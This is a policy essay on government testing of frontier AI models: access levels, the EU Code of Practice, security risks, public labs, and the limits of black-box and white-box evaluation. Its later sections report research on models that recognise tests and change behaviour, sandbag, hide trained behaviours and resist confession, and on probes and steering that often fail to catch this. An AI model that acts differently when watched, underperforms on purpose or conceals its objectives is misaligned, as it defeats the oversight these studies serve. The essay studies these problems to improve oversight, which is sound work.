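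Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026. With heavy investment soon, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. A government that relies on the upper levels instead of a public lab therefore depends on methods that are still unproven.

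Deeper access would be relatively cheap. By one very uncertain estimate, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. That last figure looks low for a team that watches a whole company around the clock. But even if the true cost is ten times higher, auditing one company for a year would probably cost less than GPT-4 cost to make.

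However, Brundage and colleagues mainly have private auditors in mind, partly so that the public does not depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise. They expect government involvement to be necessary only at AAL-4. If AVERI or an accounting firm did the audit and reported to ministers, the ministers would have a more trustworthy account than the developer's, but it would still be second-hand. To gain first-hand understanding, governments would need AISI or CAISI to be among the auditors. The proposal allows this, since it lists government bodies as possible auditors.

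### "Appropriate" access in the European code

Europe has come closest to writing a standard for access. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, agree to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, on the same terms as their own evaluation teams. "As appropriate", this includes access to activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs without permission, so that the company cannot learn the test questions.

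Nearly everything depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The Code's glossary allows three ways of meeting this standard: best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The Code does not make this link, and they acknowledge other readings are possible.

The definition of best practice is also slightly circular, because it means the methods "accepted amongst providers" as the best. If all the leading companies gave outsiders shallow access, that could become best practice. In the opening recitals, signatories recognise that they will often need to match at least the state of the art, which partly guards against this. But the state of the art in access also depends on what at least one company has been willing to give.

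The Code is more concrete about time, giving at least 20 working days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this example as a requirement, which goes a little beyond the Code's wording.

The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. It also lets the developer choose the evaluator. It doesn't give AISI or CAISI, which are both outside the EU, any right to access models.

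### What testers have received

Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Outside evaluators had about a week with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. These periods are about a quarter of the Code's 20 working days, and the shorter one was too short for AISI's standard round, which takes one to two weeks. So in length, this testing did not meet even AL1.

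Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 working days to test a model. They say that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but usually have no time to design new methods, build software for a particular model or rerun tests that failed. Some evaluations in 2025 allowed longer access, but AISI still ran short of time with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

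Access is deeper than its timing suggests, at least for safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, details of how the filters work, lists of known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign to each prompt. Much of this is AL2 access. Companies have also at times let outsiders fine-tune models or see log-probabilities. However, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had gone beyond the minimal disclosures of AL1 for training data.

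This pattern probably reflects what companies want from testers. A developer can fix a flaw in a safety filter before launch, so it has good reason to help AISI find one. Answering questions about training data benefits the company less and exposes more of its trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents, and nothing in them suggests that any tester has had deep access, information and time all at once, though governments may have received more in private.

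### Theft, secrets and staff time

Companies have reason to be cautious. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A similar leak of a frontier model could give a rival the results of years of work, or give criminals a model whose safeguards they could remove.

Lesser forms of access leak too. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover details of a commercial model's design from the scores it returned. In its last step, a model turns a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a fixed table of weights, *W*:

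scores = *Wh*

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores comes from only *d* numbers, so at most *d* of the lists can be independent of one another. Someone who collects enough lists and counts the independent ones learns *d*, which gives a good idea of the model's size. A tester with log-probabilities can do something similar, so AL2 access inevitably reveals a little of what companies keep secret.

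Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to sort these dangers by the kind of access that creates them. Drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they built a matrix that rates each kind of access as a low, medium or high contributor to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. They rated permission to read the internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Querying the model was among the safest kinds of access, though a rival could still train a copy on large numbers of its answers.

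The matrix is more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to give access. For instance, a tester who alters an isolated copy does not affect the model customers use, as long as the copy stays in its environment. The ratings are expert judgements, and the project, which Google supported, covered private evaluators, not government regulators. Governments could pose less risk because they have staff with security clearances and experience of guarding secrets, or more because they attract foreign spies. AISI is also foreign to American companies, and Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may limit which foreign nationals can see certain information.

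Testers can study a model without taking its weights away, which is the simplest answer to the fear of theft. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and build an interface that lets testers submit data for fine-tuning or request certain activations. This gives testers most of the benefits of AL2 and some of those of AL3. But they can do only what the interface allows, and they have to trust that the developer has connected it to the right model.

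Testers could instead work at the company's offices, on its machines and under supervision. Companies already do something like this in mergers, when a small "clean team" reads a rival's secrets in a closed environment and keeps them from colleagues who could exploit them. But testers using the company's machines would find it harder to hide their questions from the company, which matters if the questions draw on secret intelligence.

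Confidential computing could protect both the developer's model weights and the tester's questions. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip first produces a signed record of the software it is running. The developer and the tester each check this record, then send the weights and the questions to the enclave, which releases only the results they have agreed to share. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy tools, but only on small systems that Anthropic does not use in its products. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to become more efficient and less cumbersome, and that enclaves require everyone to be online at once.

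Another objection, perhaps harder to answer, is that deeper access takes up staff time. Company staff must build the interface, explain the model and check that testers keep to the rules, usually in the weeks before a launch, when engineers are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, to avoid negotiating each evaluation from scratch, and a single member of staff to deal with the testers. This would help, but a longer evaluation may still delay a release. Developers also often keep changing a model in its last few weeks, so the version that testers receive at the start of a 20-day period may differ a good deal from the one that customers get. Access to checkpoints throughout training would ease that problem better than a longer evaluation at the end.

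### Private weights on government computers

A developer can also put a model's weights on a government's own machines. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would be able to use it.

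The arrangement weakens the claim that frontier weights can never safely leave a company's servers, since OpenAI was willing to move some to a site with strong enough security. It also lets a government use a model on sensitive work without sending its questions to a company. But OpenAI presented the agreement as a way to use the model for scientific and national security research, not as a chance to study the model itself. A contract can let a laboratory run a model on its own hardware but forbid it to inspect the activations, fine-tune the weights or share its findings with CAISI.

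With the right permissions, such a site could give testers AL3 access to the model without any special interface and let them keep working on it long after release. They would still depend on the developer for the training data, the internal test reports and the next model. The government would also have to protect the weights, and a single leak could make every other developer less willing to follow OpenAI's example.

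## The case that public bodies must build models to understand them

A government laboratory that holds a company's weights can study the model for as long as the contract allows, but its staff have no experience of building one. People who want public labs to build models expect officials who have only tested finished ones to struggle with questions such as why a training run went wrong, or whether a company could have fixed a flaw it calls unavoidable.

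Supporters of public labs disagree about how advanced the models should be. Few give understanding as their only reason for building them, and most also want better public services or independence from a few companies.

### How advanced the public models would be

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, make the most ambitious proposal, which is for the US government to run its own data centres and develop its own models alongside private industry. Most of their paper is about the dangers of depending on a few companies, but they also argue that if AI could cause a catastrophe, the government should be at the cutting edge of safety research, which requires the means to build and test frontier models. They would also prefer that public employees, who are accountable to voters, be the first to encounter a dangerous new ability. That would require a public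 lab that matched or led the frontier, because a lab a year behind would mostly discover what company researchers had already seen.

The former British party leaders Blair and Hague (2023) made a slightly less ambitious proposal in *A New National Purpose*. They called for a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would become the "brain" of a British and later an international AI regulator. It would keep Britain's understanding and capabilities close to the cutting edge, but would push the frontier forward only if safety improved too. Blair and Hague did not say that Sentinel would train large models, but they probably expected a good deal of training. They wanted it to design new models that are easier to interpret and control, and they compared the money it would need with Google DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year. Sentinel would also need access to private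 models, so companies would give it their models' code and other details, either voluntarily or because the law required it.

Blair and Hague argued that one institution should do both research and regulation because nobody had a theory of how these models work. Developers made progress by tinkering, and people kept finding new abilities in existing models. A regulator therefore couldn't wait for scientists to settle the facts before writing rules.

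They compared Sentinel loosely to a "CERN for AI", a phrase that people have used for anything from a shared safety institute to an international project to build the most capable models. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments fund together because its accelerators would be very expensive for any one of them. An AI version could let researchers from many countries work on one large model and take the skills home. The comparison is weaker when the goal is to understand private models, because a model trained by an international lab might behave quite differently from Anthropic's or OpenAI's, whereas what physicists learn about protons at CERN applies to protons everywhere.

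The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* makes the most modest proposal. The laboratory would be one of the American research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, which exempts them from civil service pay limits. It would work for the Commerce Department, and an expanded CAISI could help oversee it. Its staff would mostly experiment on models that others had trained, though they might also build smaller ones from scratch. The Federation says evaluating models doesn't require the expense of training one at industry scale, so its proposal supports building models for research but not the claim that a government must build a frontier model.

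For most countries, a small lab or a shared one is the only realistic choice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that replicating frontier capability is neither feasible nor necessary for most of them, but that they still need people who can evaluate, adapt and operate AI systems.

How much a government learns from building a model also depends on who builds it. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists outsourcing as one of four common approaches to public AI. If a government pays a contractor to train its model, as the Lords committee suggested Britain might, the contractor gains most of the experience. Outsourcing could still be a sensible way to get a useful system, though the government might learn little about how such systems are made.

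### Know-how that nobody can write down

Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describe a kind of knowledge that people cannot put into words, which they call tacit knowledge. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how. The argument from tacit knowledge to a public lab goes like this:

1. Making a frontier model takes tacit knowledge as well as published methods.
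2. People gain that knowledge only by doing the work, or by working closely with someone who has done it.
3. A government needs the same knowledge to judge what companies tell it about their models.
4. So a government needs a lab that trains models.

The best-known evidence for the first two steps comes from nuclear weapons. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie gives the full version of the study, for which he and Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers and traced how the bomb spread between countries. In 1942 the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, because physicists thought that designing a bomb would be fairly easy once they had the nuclear material. Within three years it had about 3,000 technical staff, many working on practical problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles. Decades later, designers had some of the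 world's fastest computers but still relied on judgement. They said a newcomer with the right scientific background took five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of bomb design but couldn't get the knowledge onto paper.

The Soviet atomic bomb project shows the limits of learning from documents alone. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Soviet scientists set out to copy it but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and the work took four years, slightly longer than the original American project.

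MacKenzie cautions that this evidence has limits. All these countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The designers had an interest in stressing their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. The first tests in other countries all seem to have worked, which suggests that newcomers could recreate the missing skill, though slowly.

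AI developers have also made more of their knowledge public than bomb designers did. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) draws on a report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described the design of its V3 model, the 14.8 trillion tokens it trained on and the techniques that saved computing power. Much of the software for training models is free to download. MacKenzie calls it "black boxing" when a machine or program that anyone can buy takes over work that once required skill. But published descriptions leave things out, and whoever runs the training still has to make many interdependent decisions and recover from equipment failures.

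Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* unintentionally supports the case for building models. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business and used to work in government supercomputing, thinks a public rival to the leading companies is a bad idea. Lockwood also writes that it would be "eye-opening" for the government to train a trillion-parameter model to completion on one of its own supercomputers, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper. Lockwood meant this as a criticism of the reliability of government machines, but if it's true, officials would learn something from the attempt.

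Critics of the argument can accept all this and say that governments should simply hire people who already have the know-how, as AISI has done from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain's own bomb project is a useful test of this idea. More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote down what they remembered in a manual that they hoped would spare Britain the same labour. The copy took five years, against three for the original. Each person knew only part of the process, and their knowledge of how to work with plutonium metal was "sketchy". (Britain also had less money for nuclear material, and other parts of the state were slow to release skilled staff.)

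Britain hired those people to make a bomb, though, and a testing body would need them only to judge other people's work, which is probably much easier. An engineer who has spent three years on post-training at OpenAI could not rebuild its latest model alone, but might well notice that a company's explanation for a failed safeguard makes no sense. The international inspectors who investigated Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s borrowed weapons experts from countries that had the bomb, so the inspectorate did not have to build one. The third step of the argument is therefore the weakest, because governments can get much of the judgement they need without a lab of their own.

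Hired experts' knowledge goes out of date, especially in a field where methods change within months. A testing body would have to keep recruiting or borrowing people from the companies, and it would depend on other organisations to train them. A country with no frontier company nearby would find this harder than Britain or the United States.

Testing is itself a skill that takes practice. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of a property of sapphire, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge of how to measure it. They didn't need to learn how to make sapphire. AISI's staff needed a similar kind of skill for their two weeks of work on a better scaffold, and they gained it by testing models.

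### Research as a way to learn from others

A second argument concerns how well an institution can use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a company needs related knowledge of its own to recognize which outside discoveries matter and to use them. Companies often gain this ability, which they call absorptive capacity, through their own research, so a research budget pays for both new findings and a better grasp of other people's.

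A simple way to write the idea is

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*M*) × *K*

where *z* is the useful knowledge an organisation ends up with, *M* is what it learns from its own research, *K* is the relevant knowledge held outside it, and *γ* is the share of *K* it can absorb. That share is between 0 and 1 and rises with *M*. Suppose that a testing body does no research, absorbs a tenth of what companies show it, and has access to 100 units of knowledge. It learns 10 units. If companies open up twice as much, it learns 20. But if it instead does 10 units of its own research, and this raises the share it absorbs to four tenths, it learns 50. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone might choose a public lab over deeper access, or at least want the lab first.

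The argument applies to a government only if frontier AI is hard for outsiders to follow, research on making models would help officials follow it, and nothing cheaper would work as well.

Cohen and Levinthal warn of "lockout", in which an organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer recognises the signs that it should start again. Something like this seems to have happened in Britain. Blair and Hague say that the government's official advisers overlooked both the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Recent AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had barely mentioned large language models.

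This example also gives some support to the second premise. Cambridge and the Turing Institute did plenty of AI research, but doing it didn't help them notice the change that mattered most. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that an organisation needs some knowledge closely related to the new knowledge it wants to absorb. So a general AI institute might not help a government much, while one that trains language models might.

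The problem is the third premise. Cohen and Levinthal say that companies also gain absorptive capacity through manufacturing or by sending staff for advanced training, and that a company's own research adds little where outside knowledge is easy to learn. They were writing about companies that want to turn knowledge into products, whereas a regulator mainly needs to recognise a danger and ask about it. A regulator could learn much of what it needs from research on testing models or on what happens inside them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues for roughly this. It predicts that much of the most advanced evaluation work will stay inside the companies, and calls for governments to develop better evaluations of their own so that they can audit the companies effectively.

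Cohen and Levinthal found that companies can only partly buy absorptive capacity by hiring recruits or consultants, because newcomers take time to learn how the organisation works and what it needs. A former OpenAI engineer who joined AISI would need capable colleagues who can turn technical knowledge into advice for ministers. This is a reason to have a strong permanent research staff, but those staff could study other people's models instead of building their own.

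Absorptive capacity is a good argument for public research on language models but a much weaker one for public *frontier* models. The Federation's small experiments might provide most of the benefit, if what researchers learn from small models also applies to large ones.

### Whether builders attract better testers

According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that covers most US government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A testing body can't compete on salary, but the Federation thinks it could attract researchers by letting them work on important problems and publish the results, since many senior researchers in industry have been looking for university posts despite far lower pay. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a "virtuous cycle", in which the people a government hires to build public AI also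 become better at judging private AI.

This argument holds only if good researchers prefer places that build models, a public lab could hire them, and some of their time or knowledge would reach the testers. Lockwood disputes the second condition. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for affordable staff who care about the mission, but Lockwood says that no such people exist in AI. Lockwood adds that more money wouldn't be enough, because the best people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers, and government often drives them away with slow decisions and bureaucracy. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it would be very difficult for governments to match the companies' technical competence, mainly because of pay.

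Lockwood overstates the case, since AISI has hired many skilled people despite its lower pay. But AISI did so without building frontier models, which is also a problem for supporters of public labs. The Federation itself says that freedom and interesting problems draw researchers, and a lab could offer both while studying models that others have trained.

Some people would join a public body only if they could train large models there. But a public lab that was clearly behind the companies might not attract them, because they could do more advanced work elsewhere. Even if it attracted staff, it might take them from the testing body, leaving fewer people to test models such as Claude and GPT. The recruitment argument works only if the lab would bring new people into public service, and nobody has shown that it would.

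### Checking what companies say without their permission

The fourth argument is that a public lab can run experiments without a company's permission. Testers who rely on access need the developer's consent, or a law that makes consent unnecessary. But some of what companies tell governments is about AI methods in general rather than a particular model, and a lab that trains its own models can test those claims itself. If the results also apply to the companies' models, the government can use them to check what companies say, even if the companies refuse access.

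A company might tell ministers that it has made its model safe by removing everything about dangerous viruses from the training data, and that a criminal could not easily put the knowledge back. A public lab could test this method without asking the company for anything, by training one model with that material and one without, then trying to teach the second what it lacks. With enough computing power and experienced staff, the lab could also have repeated OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, which few outsiders were equipped to do.

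The lab could do much less to check a claim such as "our new model does not deceive its users", because it would need the company's model. Lockwood argues more broadly that frontier models will stay in private hands unless the government intervenes, so safety researchers will have to work with the companies to make any real difference.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a public lab to check companies' claims, even those about methods. Krueger told the Canadian committee that companies published most of their research until perhaps five years earlier and now release very little. A public lab can't repeat an experiment if it doesn't know how the company did it. If it guesses and gets a different result, the company can say that its own method is better, or that large models behave differently from small ones. Such objections are harder to make against a lab closer to the frontier, which is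 one of the better reasons for a public lab to build more than small models. Krueger asked instead that independent experts be able to see what data a company used and how it trained the model.

Public bodies can also depend less on companies' word without training models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) agrees that the US government should not rely wholly on industry statements about what models can do. Its suggestions include government teams that evaluate models directly and government auditors inside each frontier company. An auditor could check a claim about the company's actual model, which a public lab could not. But the auditor would need access, which a company or a future government could deny. A public lab would not depend on that access, though its work could answer only some of the questions officials would want to ask.

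### Five questions of fact

Supporters of today's testing, of deeper access and of public labs disagree partly because they expect different answers to five factual questions. How much do testers miss when they cannot examine a model's weights and activations? How much more do they miss if they cannot see how the developer trained it? Do the most important warnings appear in finished models, or earlier, in companies' internal research and unreleased systems? Can governments count on access when a company wants to refuse it or is in another country? And when public bodies build a model, or download one and experiment on it, how much of what they learn also applies to private frontier models?

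## What testers miss without a model's weights and internal activity

A tester with black-box access learns about a model by running it many times and watching what it does. This works well for common behaviour, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour because a popular model is used far more times in a day than any test can run it.

### Behaviour too rare to see

Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every million uses. If testers run it *n* times, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance that they see the behaviour at least once is

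1 − 0.999999ⁿ

For 10,000 runs, this comes to about 1%, so the testers will almost certainly report that they found nothing. But if customers use the model 100 million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

If testers see no dangerous behaviour in *n* runs, they can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 incidents a day if the model ran 100 million times a day. Testers would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour. They might manage that many runs for short questions, but not for long tasks. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at its simulated network attack. Three million attempts of that length would take 300 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as DeepSeek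 used to train V3.

Holding the weights would let testers run as many copies of the model as their computers could handle, but they would still need luck to see a rare behaviour. Whether deeper access helps beyond running more copies depends on why the behaviour is rare. If the model has a tiny chance of giving a certain reply each time it is asked a certain question, log-probabilities can reveal this, as long as the testers have thought of the reply. If the model behaves badly every time, but only in response to one unusual prompt in a million, the testers have to find that prompt. Gradients can guide their search, though it may still fail.

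These calculations all assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, more runs will only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Test environments can reveal a lot to the AI inside them. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on the institute's research platform. Despite staff precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

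Evaluation awareness matters to testers only if it changes what the model does, and the best evidence that it does is still the o3 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. When the researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

The experiment needed more than black-box access, but a developer could let testers edit a model's reasoning this way without handing over the weights.

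A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and then there is nothing for testers to remove. To find such cases, researchers can use a probe, a simple calculation on the model's activations. In its most basic form, they run the model on prompts that look like tests and on similar prompts that look like real use. They then subtract one average from the other:

*v* = average of *h* on test-like prompts − average of *h* on realistic prompts

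Here *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, and *v* is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". When the model processes a new input, the probe measures how far *h* points along *v*. Researchers can also weaken this signal by subtracting a multiple of *v* from *h* as the model runs. This is called steering, and it can make the model act more as if the situation were real.

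Anthropic used probes of this kind on Mythos Preview, along with a tool that puts activations into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. If those figures are right, a tester who read only the chain of thought would have noticed about one in nine cases of awareness. In a separate analysis with a newer tool, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time even though the model never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed signals of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of bad behaviour became somewhat more common.

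These experiments need white-box access because testers must read the activations to find the signal and change them to suppress it. It would have helped AISI test GPT-6 Astra, which often suspected that the supply-chain test was a simulation. Staff could have used steering to weaken that suspicion, then rerun the test and counted the attacks again.

The new count would not have been the true rate either. A direction in a model's activations may represent several things at once, and steering the model along it can change behaviour for unrelated reasons. In one set of experiments in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. So if a steered model behaves worse, testers have good reason to distrust the original result, but they still don't know how the model will behave with customers.

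### AISI's sandbagging game

Sandbagging causes a similar problem when testers measure what a model can do. In 2025 AISI ran a game, with help from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, to see whether testers could detect sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom, who worked on the game, summarised the results.

A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform and three of which were benign. A blue team then had to work out which were which. It could compare each model with a small one it trusted, but not with the other four. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that other researchers had designed to detect deception, then another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models.

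After the first round, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. It put the probability for one of the real sandbaggers at only 25%, and described that model in its report as "the only model that should be deployed". With fine-tuning, the team got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, but would also get one or none right about one time in five.

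Both kinds of error in the game would be serious for a government. An institute that made the same mistakes with real models would have cleared a dangerous one and falsely accused three developers of releasing models that hid their abilities. After a few false accusations, ministers might reasonably stop listening to the institute.

Looking inside the models helped a little. Taylor and Bloom considered the probes the most promising first-round method because they correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on several tests. But the probes also flagged a benign model and failed on the other sandbagger. After the game, the researchers tried more white-box methods. Adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt deliberate underperformance, took a lot of computing power and worked only sometimes. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features a person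 may be able to interpret. Some features in the sandbagging models looked suspicious, but Taylor and Bloom thought this method perhaps left too much room for personal interpretation.

Fine-tuning was more useful than the final score suggests. Training on a single correct example of the right kind of task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. The blue team also ran out of time to train the models on all the hacking tasks. Later analysis showed that such training would have greatly improved the score of the sandbagger the team missed. Taylor and Bloom think fine-tuning might have been enough if the team had had more time and had not already been misled by other methods.

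Fine-tuning needs only grey-box access, so a government worried about sandbagging might gain more from a few extra weeks of grey-box access than from full white-box access for the usual short period.

Taylor and Bloom's study used one blue team and a handful of models, too few to show how often testers would catch a sandbagging model. It is also unclear whether real cases would be easier or harder to catch. The models in the study had simply learned to underperform, whereas a real sandbagger would probably need to reason about when to do so, and its chain of thought might reveal this. In a trial game, the blue team easily caught a model that made obviously intentional mistakes. But a real sandbagger might be harder to catch because it could resist fine-tuning, which these models did not.

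### Which tools find hidden behaviour

AuditBench compares the tools on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems that have none. They made four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a stronger method on half of each group.

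An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and ended with ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of nearly 900 investigations per tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Attempts in which it found the behaviour |
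|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. With text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. The other two let the agent have the model write what a user might say next, or choose the first words of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them, because the agent rarely used them well by itself. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow all of this, but a developer could offer it to testers without revealing anything about the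 model's internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues write in a shorter account of the work that the five white-box tools helped ["primarily on easier targets"]. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools' average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the tools made a difference of less than one percentage point. On the two groups with the stronger training, the tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

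Some tools worked better on particular models than these averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight by showing features connected with regulation, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in plain English, raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but getting the model to write users' messages exposed it in nearly every attempt.

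The agent often had the evidence and failed to use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming tests, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Human testers might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier audit in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the same tools.

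White-box tools could also look better than they are, because training a model to have one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations, while a behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to spot.

AuditBench weakens the claim that testers need internal access to find hidden behaviour in general. It provides much less evidence about evaluation awareness, because none of its 14 behaviours disappears when the model recognises a test. A tester who asks the right question will see the behaviour, and black-box tools are good at producing many different questions. But asking more questions may not help if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

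### How far developers trust their own tools

In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, was on the right track and had a real chance of success. By that December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

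Anthropic's own team has now made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have made good progress, and Anthropic uses them as the basis for some of its product monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has the training data and the people who built the models as well as the weights, so a government that received only the weights could hardly expect its own readings to be more reliable.

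Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of these translation tools. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the original activations from that text:

activations → text → rebuilt activations

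Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations that closely match the originals. The text should therefore carry much of the information in the originals, and it usually reads like a sensible description. But training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so a fluent explanation can still be wrong. Anthropic's researchers used other methods to check their main findings, including Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being evaluated, which they found before its release.

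An outside tester could not build such a tool from the model's answers, or even from its activations, because both parts of the tool start as copies of the model. The tester would need either the weights or a version of the tool made by the developer. In one automated test, AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. This is more encouraging than AuditBench's results for white-box tools, but it comes from a single misaligned model.

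Probes for one specific problem may be further along. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that appears when a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, and probes that can detect it as the model works, using little compute. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in such results. The finding is still plausible, because testers can find many examples of this kind of cheating and check the probe against them. They can't do the same for a dangerous tendency that nobody has yet seen, because they have no examples of it.

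Testers learn more from a worrying interpretability result than from a reassuring one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". If a probe suggests that a model is concealing something, testers can design an experiment to check, but if the probe finds nothing, the model may be safe or the probe may be measuring the wrong thing.

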